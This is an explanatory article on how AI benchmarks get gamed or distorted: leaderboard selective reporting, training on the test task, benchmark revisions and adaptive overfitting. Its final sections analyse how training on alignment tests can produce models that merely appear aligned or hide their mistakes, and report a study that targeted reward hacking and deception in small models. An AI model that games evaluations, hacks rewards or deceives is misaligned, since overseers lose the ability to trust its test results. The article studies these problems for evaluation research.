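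Arena also stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This reply disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who argued that if companies can test dozens of versions and publish only the best, Arena is encouraging them to game its scores, and the public learns nothing about the versions that did badly.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and allowing each company perhaps three private versions at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but their case for full disclosure doesn't depend on who makes it. Arena promised a milder remedy. If a company had tested more than 10 versions in parallel, Arena would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived after release. The site's *Leaderboard Policy*, published under the name LMArena, includes a similar rule.

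How well this works depends on what Arena does with the old votes. If it combines 3,000 votes from before the release with 2,000 new ones, an 11-point gain from luck shrinks only to about 7 points. If it counts only the new votes, the gain disappears at once. Arena can easily and completely fix this part of the problem by discarding the votes that a company used to make its choice.

### Practising the task without seeing the test

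Private testing also gives companies data on what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all prompts on the site. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To test how much such data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on mixtures with 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a separate set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another model as the judge. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate against Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no general improvement. Arena fairly objected that ArenaHard has no human voters and that the result doesn't show how much a model would gain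 on the live leaderboard.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this kind of practice *training on the test task*. It means using knowledge of the task during training, without necessarily seeing any of the test's questions. For example, a developer who expects multiple-choice questions can include thousands of other multiple-choice questions in the training data. This differs from *contamination*, in which the test's own questions or answers get into the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating, but developers do it to different extents, which distorts comparisons between their models.

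Developers can fit training data to a benchmark without writing any practice questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares web documents with benchmark questions. One program scores a sample of documents by their similarity to the nearest benchmark question. A second program learns to predict those scores, so developers can select the documents with the highest predicted scores from a much larger collection. Even the top documents were only moderately similar to the benchmark questions, so a search for copied questions would probably find nothing.

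Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how much such practice matters by comparing 56 models from before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to describe training methods that might amount to practising for tests. Among models trained with the same amount of computing power, the newer ones scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, the set of grade-school mathematics problems.

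The researchers then gave every model the same extra practice before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Afterwards, the gap between newer and older models was about half a point on both tests, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones much less, as expected if the newer ones had already practised.

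Memorised answers could have produced a similar pattern, so the researchers also changed the format of the questions. Two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, normally don't show the model a list of options. The program that runs the test calculates which answer the model finds most likely as a continuation of the question. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote both tests as multiple choice, and ran MMLU without a list of options:

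| Test | Gap without a list of options | Gap with multiple choice | Gap with multiple choice after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MMLU | 0.8 points | 6.8 points | 0.5 points |

If the newer models had memorised answers, they should have had an advantage in both formats. They had a clear advantage only when they saw a list of options, so their higher MMLU scores mostly reflected skill at multiple choice. This is a good example of causal Goodhart, because training had improved one cause of a high score but left the knowledge MMLU is meant to measure about the same.

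The correction also changed how models compared with one another. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models looked much better than the Llama 2 and Pythia models, and Pythia did no better than guessing. Afterwards, the scores of all three families changed with computing power in about the same way. Progress since November 2023, measured by the best scores achievable with a given amount of computing power, shrank to about a sixth of its apparent size.

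Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare their approach to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 metres above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude rather than banning it. Developers' preparation of models for a test is similarly hard to detect or forbid, so the researchers recommend giving every model the same preparation.

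The evidence is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K, because training on multiple-choice questions from other tests mostly teaches a model the format, while training on 600,000 mathematics examples may also improve its mathematics. If the newer models had become better at mathematics, giving the older ones so much training could have hidden the improvement. Outsiders can apply the method only to models whose developers let others retrain them, which excludes most leading models. The results also describe models from 2024 and earlier.

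Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained each model on a single question with a known answer, mainly to teach it the format. They then had the model answer each test question many times and rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer, without ever showing it the correct one.

Wang and Heckel applied their procedure to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to versions of it that other researchers had trained further for mathematical reasoning. In published results, those versions scored on average 27 points higher than the original. After the procedure, the difference almost disappeared. One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a much stronger model and kept a consistent advantage, so the procedure doesn't simply make every model look the same.

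Wang and Heckel also checked whether the models were just adapting to particular questions by training them on half of the MATH500 test and measuring accuracy on the other half. The two results were nearly identical. Their method measures what a model can do once it is familiar with a task. That is the right comparison for researchers who want to know which training method improves reasoning, but someone who will use the model without further training may care more about the ordinary score.

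### Why hiding the tasks changes what developers do

Equal practice corrects for what developers have already done, but an evaluator can also try to change what they choose to do. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice as a game between an evaluator and a developer. The evaluator wants models to do well on every task that matters to society but knows only some of those tasks. The developer knows some too, perhaps including some the evaluator doesn't. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, the developer trains a model to get the highest score it can, and the evaluator tests the model.

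If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed list that leaves out some tasks can guarantee the best result for society. This is true even if no test questions leak, because the developer only needs to know which skills count.

Suppose four skills, A to D, matter equally. The developer has 100 units of effort, and a model's score on each skill is the square root of the effort spent on it. The evaluator has tests only for A and B. If it keeps this secret and says that it will test one skill at random from its collection, the result depends on what the developer believes is in that collection:

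| What the developer believes | Effort on A, B, C, D | Average score on A and B | Average score on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A and B count, because the evaluator has published its list | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| A and B each have a 40% chance of selection, C and D 10% | 47, 47, 3, 3 | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| All four are equally likely | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The evaluator's measured score is highest when the list of tests is public, which is also when society gets the worst model. Keeping the list secret lowers that score but raises the model's average across all four skills. This is partly because the developer, not knowing which skills are tested, also prepares for C and D, which the evaluator has no tests for.

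The bluff fails if the developer guesses that C and D are missing, or has never thought of them. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society is at most

4 × *B* × *d*,

where *B* is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task, and *d* measures how far the developer's beliefs are from the tasks' real importance. If the beliefs are right, *d* is zero and so is the loss. In the middle row of the table, *B* is 10 and *d* is 0.3, so the formula allows a loss of 12 points when the actual loss is only 0.7. The proof therefore shows which way the incentives point, but it gives little idea of how large the loss would be in practice.

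They also ran simulations with 400 tasks based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The tasks drew on eight skills, but the evaluator knew of only four. When the evaluator kept the tasks hidden, a developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks trained a nearly ideal model. The result was well below that when the evaluator published the list of tasks, however many it included. Developers in the simulation have a fixed capacity, so improving one skill always weakens another. Real developers can often improve several skills at once, and customers give them reasons to work on skills that no benchmark covers, so secrecy may help less in practice.

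Secrecy also has drawbacks. A score from one random task is very noisy. Testing *k* tasks divides the variance by about *k*, but if the evaluator reveals the tasks with the results, developers learn more about what it tests. Over repeated rounds, they can specialise again unless the evaluator keeps finding and filling gaps in its collection. Private tests such as Cognition's FrontierCode are also harder for outsiders to check. Cognition sells its own models, and an evaluator that didn't would have less reason to misuse the secrecy, but the public would still have to trust that its hidden tasks are sound.

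## What happens when an indicator is revised repeatedly

An evaluator who keeps adding tasks to a hidden collection makes it harder to game, but also changes what the score means from one round to the next. Public tests need revising because models start to score near the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how this happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. When the test came out in 2020, GPT-3 had the best score, 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 reached 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and AI companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU scores. MMLU's lead author, Dan Hendrycks, later co-wrote a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam.

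Many indicators are repeatedly revised because a test saturates, its questions leak into training data, or somebody finds mistakes in the answers. When the test's owners replace some of the questions, they introduce new errors. Keeping the old version is also risky, because people gradually fit their models to a test they reuse.

### Why gaps grow when easy questions go

Imagine a test of 10 questions on which model A gets 8 right and model B gets 9, including 7 that both get right. The test's owner drops those 7 because they don't separate the two models. Of the three that remain, A gets one right and B gets two, so their scores are now 33% and 67%. The gap has grown from 10 points to 33, though neither model has changed. Whenever both models pass every question that the owner drops,

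new gap = old gap / share of questions kept,

which here is 10 / 0.3. The wider gap is no better supported than the narrow one. B is ahead by one question on both versions, and if a badly worded question decided the first result, it decided the second too.

The revision can also change how a third model ranks against the others. Suppose model C got 6 of the 7 dropped questions right and 2 of the other 3. It tied with A on the old test, at 8 out of 10, but scores twice as high as A on the new one, because the revision removed one of C's mistakes and none of A's.

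Artificial Analysis (2026) revised CritPt, a set of 70 research-level physics questions, in this way. It dropped the 30 questions that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 61%. If both models solved all 30 dropped questions, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set, and the gap would be 6 points instead of 11.

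The new CritPt is part of version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, released in October 2026, nine months after version 4. Four of version 5's nine tests carried over unchanged, and they make up 35% of the total. When version 5 came out, the gap between the best model and the best *open-weights* model (one that anyone can download) widened from 3 points to 12. Artificial Analysis counts Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weights model, although its developer had not yet released the weights.

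Results for single models show how much the new version stretches the scale. Many models have effort settings, which control how much work they put into an answer. The gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at its lowest and highest settings was 10 points on version 4.3 and 20 on version 5. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the gap grew from 20 points to 29. Similar stretching would turn a 3-point gap into about 4 to 6 points, so stretching probably explains less than half of the change.

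The choice of tests probably explains much of the rest. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 25 points behind Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench-Science, a new test of scientific research tasks, 31 points behind on a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, and 16 behind on CritPt. These three tests have weights of 15%, 10% and 10%, so together they account for more than 8 of the 12 points. Someone who wants a model for scientific work should take the new gap seriously, but it would be wrong to say that open-weights models fell 9 points further behind in October.

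### How new tasks changed METR's trend

METR has revised its tasks twice since Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon with a suite of 170. In January 2026 it added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. Most of the removals and alterations concerned tasks with confusing descriptions, faulty scoring programs or easy opportunities for reward hacking. Fewer than half of the 228 tasks in the new suite were unchanged from the old one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports the effect on models that it tested with both:

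| | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Horizon of GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Horizon of GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Progress looks faster on the new suite because it gave older models shorter horizons and newer models longer ones than the old suite did. Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times GPT-4's on the old suite and 91 times on the new one. Extending the trend since 2023 by two years would multiply today's horizon by 21 using the old doubling time and by 48 using the new one.

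METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The choice of tasks had a larger effect on the doubling time than anything ErnestScribbler tried when reanalysing the human times. If three revisions in a row each raised the measured pace by as much as this one did, the measured pace would double without any change in the models.

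The new figure of 131 days is within the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but this is weak evidence that the two suites agree. METR calculated the interval to show how much the result might vary with a completely new set of tasks. These two suites share many tasks, so their results should differ by less.

The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR did not retest its oldest models. Retesting GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to METR's set-up, so it used their old results in both calculations. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds, roughly 13 doublings below that of Opus 4.5. If the three oldest models' horizons had also roughly halved on the new suite, as GPT-4's did, the gap would grow to about 14 doublings and the long-run doubling time would fall to roughly 182 days.

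METR changed its testing software at the same time, and measured the effect of this separately by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, perhaps because its instructions happened to suit them. Overall, changing the software affected the results much less than changing the tasks did.

### Why Claude Opus 4.6 had such a wide interval

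The additional long tasks at first made estimates for the best models more precise. The top of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Then Opus 4.6 came out in February, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February already describes the new suite as "nearly saturated".

To find a model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails. It had very few for Opus 4.6, which, according to Cotra, solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 30 hours and a model passes 60% of them. Its 50% horizon must be longer than 30 hours, but how much longer depends on how quickly success falls off beyond 30 hours, which no task in the suite can measure. With a slope of 1 in METR's formula, the horizon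 would be 40 hours, and with a slope of 0.3 it would be 77.

Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* says the later estimate of about 12 hours came after METR corrected its fitting procedure in March, and attributes the change to that correction. The final interval of 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the pace METR now reports.

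Kinniment and colleagues found a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, with Time Horizon 2, the suite METR released in November 2026. That is between the two figures from Time Horizon 1.1, which were 131 days for the period since 2023 and 89 days for the period since 2024. The tasks, the models and the period all differ, so the new figure doesn't show on its own whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

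Extending the suite again will be expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Nguyen and Fithian say that about four people typically attempt each task, which would bring the cost to $32,000 per task. Many experienced programmers would have to leave their jobs for weeks to take part.

Cotra also wonders whether very long tasks still measure the same thing. METR looks for tasks that can't be split into independent parts, but a team can usually divide up a month-long project. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, a model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size. A colleague of Cotra's suggested measuring how many days a large team would need instead of how long one person would take. This might measure difficulty better, but METR could not simply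 add the results to its existing series.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Phan and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* to stay hard for longer than MMLU. They asked experts to submit questions and tested them on several leading models. Only questions that stumped the models went on to human review. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, from which they selected the final 2,500.

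The best score on the full exam was 8% in early 2025. Lee gives a higher starting figure, 13.4%, for OpenAI's o3-mini, which took only the text questions because it can't read images. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%, and in November Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, which could use tools.

The starting score was low partly because the makers had removed questions that models could already answer. As a rough illustration, suppose that all 70,000 attempts were separate questions and that one model had solved the 57,000 that the filter rejected. If the exam had included all 70,000, a model that scored 8% on the remaining 13,000 would have scored 83% overall, and one that scored 74.2% on them would have scored 95%. The gain would then be 12 points instead of 66. The real figures would differ, because many attempts were variations on the same question and different models solved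 different ones.

Selecting for failure also keeps questions on which a model was unlucky. Suppose a model always answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly, always fails another 40, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20. If the test's makers keep only the questions it fails in one run, they keep the 40 it can't do and about 10 of the 20 uncertain ones. The model starts with a score of zero on these roughly 50 questions because they were chosen from its failures. When it takes the test again, it gets about 5 of the 10 uncertain questions right and scores about 10%, an improvement due entirely to luck.

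Now suppose its successor can also reliably answer the 20 uncertain questions and 15 of the 40 that the first model always failed. The successor scores 75% on the original questions, a gain of 25 points. On the selected ones it gets 25 out of 50, or 50%, a gain of 40 points over the first model's second attempt. The selected test also puts the first model at a disadvantage against an equally good rival with different strengths, because the makers kept only questions that the first model had failed.

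The rule for CritPt avoids most of this problem. Artificial Analysis dropped questions that seven models had solved every time, so it did not keep a question just because one model had a bad run.

A filter for hard questions also keeps many questions whose official answers are wrong, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and a model solves 80% of the other 950. The model fails 190 of the sound questions and usually all 50 of the faulty ones, so the filter raises the share of faulty questions from 5% to about 21%. Expert reviewers can remove some of them, but the questions are hard for reviewers too. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions.

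Errors in a test's answer key make it hard to tell how close the test is to saturation. If a fifth of the official answers were wrong, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 80%. A score of 74.2% would then mean the model got about 93% of the questions with correct official answers right.

In October 2026 the Artificial Analysis index replaced the exam with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions from the same organisations, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 68% on it and GPT-6 Astra scores 64%. Half of the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. Both models score 78% on the reasoning half, so the gap comes entirely from the knowledge half, where they score 58% and 50%. If 80% of the questions had tested reasoning, the scores would have been 74% and 72%.

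The 68% and the 74.2% don't belong in the same series, because both the questions and the models are different, so the lower score doesn't mean that AI got worse. Running several models on both versions, with the same tools, would show how the two sets of scores correspond.

### How people overfit a test by reusing it

A test can become misleading even if the questions never change and nobody sees the answers. Suppose someone enters a competition with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and submits 100 sets of random answers. Each set scores about 50%, and the best will score about 54% by luck. The person then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50% and, for each question, submits the majority answer across all 100 sets. This final submission will score about 60%, although the person hasn't read the questions. With 1,000 random sets, the same method produces about 79%. On new questions,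 either submission would score 50%.

The trick works because each published score reveals a little about the hidden answers. Researchers who keep the changes that raise a score do something similar unintentionally. Some of those changes improve the model, and others only happen to suit the questions in the test.

The size of the possible error depends on whether people choose what to test in advance. If they fix *k* models before seeing any results, the largest error across *n* questions is typically of order

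√(log *k* / *n*).

The chance that one score is off by more than *e* is at most 2 × exp(−2*ne*²). With *k* models there are *k* chances for such an error, so *e*² has to grow in proportion to log *k* to keep the total chance small.

If people choose each model after seeing the earlier scores, the error can be of order

√(*k* / *n*).

Suppose they learn from each score only whether a change helped. After *k* scores there are 2*ᵏ* possible sequences of results, and each could lead to a different final model. The test would have to be accurate for all of these models, so 2*ᵏ* replaces *k* in the first formula, and the logarithm of 2*ᵏ* is proportional to *k*.

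For 1,000 questions and 100 looks, the formulas give about 0.07 for fixed choices and 0.32 for adaptive ones. The formulas leave out constant factors, so these figures are not predictions of the exact error. In the example above, picking the best random set added 4 points and combining the sets added 10.

Two methods from 2015 limit the damage. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that sits between the researcher and the *held-out test*, which is kept out of training and used only to check the result. The program compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the held-out test. If the two are close, it reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the test. If they differ by more than a set threshold, it reports the test score with some random noise added. The researcher therefore learns about the test mainly when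 a model has overfitted, and the program limits how many of these noisy scores it reports.

Adding suitable noise to every answer also improves the general guarantee and can keep the error for adaptive looks to roughly *k*^(1/4)/√*n*, again leaving out constants and logarithms. For 1,000 questions and 100 looks, this is 0.10, much closer to the figure for fixed choices than to 0.32.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for public leaderboards. The leaderboard reports a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a minimum step, and otherwise shows the old best again. Suppose the best score so far is 50% and the step is 5 points. A random set of answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions has less than one chance in a thousand of reaching 55%, so the 100 random sets would probably reveal only that none of them was good enough. The error of the best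 score is at most of order (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which for 1,000 questions is 0.23 after 100 submissions and only 0.25 after 10,000. A drawback is that participants don't hear about small but real improvements.

### How much reuse has hurt in practice

Experience with image recognition suggests that the worst case is rare. For years, researchers had compared models on the same 50,000 test images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made a new test by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test, which at first looks like severe overfitting.

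But the models kept almost the same ranking, and the better ones lost slightly less accuracy than the others. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, newer models should have lost more, because they came after many more rounds of testing. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) found that most of this apparent overfitting came from an error in making the new test. Recht and colleagues had asked people whether each photograph fitted its label, and chose new images with about the same rate of agreement as the old ones. Because only a few people judged each image, some images got a high rate by luck and were less clear than they seemed. Correcting for this reduced the drop in accuracy from 11.7 points to 3.6.

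Competitions on the website Kaggle provide a larger sample. Participants see their scores on one part of the test data while they work, and the organisers use another part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the two scores in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Kaggle limits how often people can submit, which probably helps prevent overfitting.

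The results are good partly because people rarely exploit scores in the way the majority trick requires. They mostly try sensible changes and check whether the new model scores higher than the old one. Good models also tend to make many of the same mistakes, so testing another similar model reveals less new information about the test set than *k* suggests.

Hardt, who also worked on the Kaggle study, has since written a book about benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". The ImageNet evidence fits this view. Models' absolute scores did not carry over to new images, but their ranking did, and researchers who followed the ranking found better models. For language models, the work by Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and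 Hardt suggests that preparing models for a type of task now distorts comparisons even when nobody has overfitted to particular questions.

The reassuring results may not apply to current AI development for two further reasons. Companies can have AI agents test thousands of small changes and keep whatever raises the score, which makes *k* much larger and leaves less room for people to judge which changes are sensible. Many new tests are also much smaller than ImageNet. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 tasks, and the CritPt subset has 40 questions worth 2.5 points each. With 40 questions and 100 looks, even the formula for choices fixed in advance gives 0.34.

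### Retiring a test

When a benchmark has too many flaws, its owners or users can stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues it had helped to create, was no longer useful. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, the reasons were that models had seen some of the issues in training and that many of the automated tests OpenAI had audited rejected correct solutions.

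Faulty tests account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose 50 of the 500 problems have tests that reject correct solutions. These make up a fifth of the best model's failures when it solves 250 problems, and two thirds when it solves 425. A score above 90% would require passing some of the faulty tests, so it might be a sign of contamination rather than skill.

In METR's study with maintainers, only one of 27 changes that failed the tests turned out to be acceptable. This result and OpenAI's audit seem to conflict, but the difference may come from the models studied. METR's changes came from a range of models, including some from 2024 that failed many problems whose tests were sound. Faulty tests would account for a larger share of the best models' remaining failures in 2026.

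Retiring an indicator stops people from reading meaning into the last few points, but it also ends a series that goes back years. The loss is smaller if someone keeps running the old test on a few new models for a while, because those results can link the old test to its successor.

### Linking one version to the next

When researchers have tested models on both versions, they can estimate how much harder the new one is, for example with an item response model like Epoch AI's. METR's comparison of its first two suites shows why it helps to retest many models. Opus 4.5's horizon rose by 11%, so retesting only that model would have made the suites seem almost equivalent. But GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by at least 35%, so no single conversion factor would have worked for all three.

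METR retested 14 of the 33 models it had tested on its first suite. Some of the others were no longer available. Developers continue to withdraw old models, so a link between an indicator's old and new versions may become impossible to make if it is delayed. Errors in the links also build up. If each link adds an independent error of 10%, the total error after nine revisions is about 30%. Errors in the same direction would add up faster.

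Artificial Analysis now revises its Intelligence Index as needed to reflect current use and tracks capability over time with a separate Progress Index, which uses one continuous scale. This is sensible because the best tests for choosing a model this month are seldom the best for measuring change over five years. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that anyone who extends time horizons to longer tasks should also publish plots of how difficulty for AI rises with the time a task takes humans. Readers could then see whether a doubling of the time horizon on the new suite means roughly what it did on the old one.

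### Private tests and what outsiders can no longer check

Since October 2026, tests with private questions or held-out answers have made up 60% of the Artificial Analysis index, the first time they have been a majority. A model can't memorise a question that never appears in public, so private tests should stay useful for longer. Evaluators still have to protect the questions, because testing a model means sending them to it. METR, for example, requires companies that run open-source models for it to keep no data from its private tasks.

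Keeping the questions secret does not prevent overfitting through repeated use of a test. In the example with random answers, the person never saw a question and needed only the scores. A company can overfit to a private test in the same way if it gets feedback on hundreds of unreleased versions, so a limit on submissions or a rule like the Ladder's is still useful.

The main drawback of a private test is that outsiders can't find its mistakes. People could measure the error rate in MMLU and dispute the chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions and the official answers. A private test with the same faults would just look hard. Outsiders also can't judge whether the questions cover the skill in the test's name, or whether they favour one company's style of answer. For example, Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis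 runs the test, so readers don't have to rely on Cognition to report the scores, but they still have to trust that Cognition's tasks and grading criteria are sound.

One compromise is to publish a sample of the questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had been public from its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, and released a new public subset, chosen so that models get similar results on it and on the private questions. Outsiders can use the sample to see what the questions are like and estimate how many in the test are faulty, but they can't correct individual private questions. Developers can also practise on the sample.

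An independent reviewer could check the whole test under a confidentiality agreement. Owners could also publish each private test when they retire it. That would let anyone recheck the old scores, though possibly years after companies and governments had relied on them.

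## Training and selecting models on alignment tests

If a company's new model fails a public or private alignment test, the company can discard the model and train another in a different way, or it can train the same model until it passes. A pass is much better evidence of alignment if the company discarded the failed model and trained another.

Imagine a company has a long list of training methods, 10% of which produce an aligned model. Its alignment test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If the company trains 1,000 models by different methods, 100 are aligned and 900 are not. Of the aligned models, 90 pass, and so do 90 of the misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

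Now suppose the company trains the models to pass the test. Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its score. A misaligned model could improve its score by becoming aligned, or just by behaving well in situations like those in the test. If the second is always easier, all 1,000 models end up passing but only 100 are aligned, so passing leaves the probability that a model is aligned at 10%.

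Discarding models that fail works better because no model is trained to pass, so passing is as strong evidence of alignment as it normally is. But only 18% of the models pass, so the company would have to train between five and six on average to get one that does, and few companies could afford that with their largest models.

### Between selecting and training

Developers rarely do either of these in a pure form. They look at which methods scored well, combine or adjust them and try again, usually aiming for the highest score rather than any pass. This is *hill-climbing*, which means keeping each change that raises a chosen score. It exploits a test less efficiently than direct training does, because the developer gets one score per finished model, whereas direct training computes how to adjust every weight at every step. But the developer's later models are no longer independent of the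 test.

A small extension of the example shows how quickly this matters. Some of the 820 models that would have failed now pass because the developer made adjustments that suit the test but don't change whether a model is aligned:

| Share of failing models that the adjustments get through | Models that pass | Share of those that are aligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 50% |
| 10% | 262 | 35% |
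| 50% | 590 | 16% |
| All | 1,000 | 10% |

Most of the damage comes early because misaligned models that fail far outnumber aligned models that pass. If a company patches the specific behaviour an audit flagged and then reruns the audit, the audit may lose much of its value after a few repairs.

### When training on a test pays

So far the share of aligned models has stayed at 10%, but training on a good test might raise it. A developer who rewards honest answers in thousands of situations may well get a more honest model. Bayes' rule separates this benefit from the harm to the test:

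odds of alignment after a pass = base odds × likelihood ratio.

The base odds are the number of aligned models divided by the number of misaligned ones. The likelihood ratio is the chance that an aligned model passes divided by the chance that a misaligned one does. In the first example, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 1/9 × 9 = 1, or a probability of 50%. If training on the test raises the share of aligned models to 50% but lowers the likelihood ratio from 9 to 2, those odds become 1 × 2 = 2, or 67%. The company is then more likely to end up with an aligned model, even though the test is much less informative.

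Training on the test is better than simple selection when it raises the base odds by a larger factor than it lowers the ratio. If training raised the share of aligned models only to 20%, the base odds would be 1/4, and the ratio would have to stay above 4 for training to be better. The ratio can fall below 1. For example, if a company rewards models for admitting few mistakes, models that hide their mistakes may get the best scores, and a pass would then be evidence against honesty.

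The timing of training may matter too. A weak model might only be able to appear honest by being honest, so early training could shape the aims it later keeps. A more capable model that already has other aims might only learn to hide them. Nobody knows the base odds or the ratio for a real frontier model, so developers can use the formula to identify what to measure, but not yet to make the choice.

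The argument for discarding models also relies on a weak assumption, that each attempt is independent. A company's methods usually come from the same people and are applied to similar data. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that 40% of the company's methods work and a three-in-four chance that none do. The average is still 10%, and if the first model passes, the probability that it is aligned is still 50%. But if five models fail before one passes, the probability is only 12%, because the failures make it more likely that none of the methods work.

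Using several tests can help. If a model had to pass two tests as good as the one above, with independent errors, the probability that a passing model is aligned would rise to 90%, although only 9% of models would pass both. But selection helps little when few models are aligned to begin with and the test is weak. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are just twice as likely to pass as the rest, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

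### Automated researchers that climbed alignment benchmarks

A company can also aim for both benefits by optimising for some tests and holding others out. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026. They had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten alignment failures in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

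Five agents worked on each failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours. In each attempt, an agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and posted it where the other agents could see it before their next attempt. Across all runs, the agents proposed 1,601 methods.

The score for each failure came from three to five benchmarks. The agents knew the benchmarks' names and the model's starting scores but never saw the questions, and a monitor rejected any method that used benchmark data. The researchers kept another benchmark completely hidden from the agents. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

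For each benchmark, they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 40% to 70% on a benchmark has closed half of the gap to 100%. The agents maximised the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A model that closes 64% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, although the ordinary average would be 43%.

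The best methods improved every failure, but by very different amounts, as Chen and colleagues report:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it believes to be false when under pressure | 82% |
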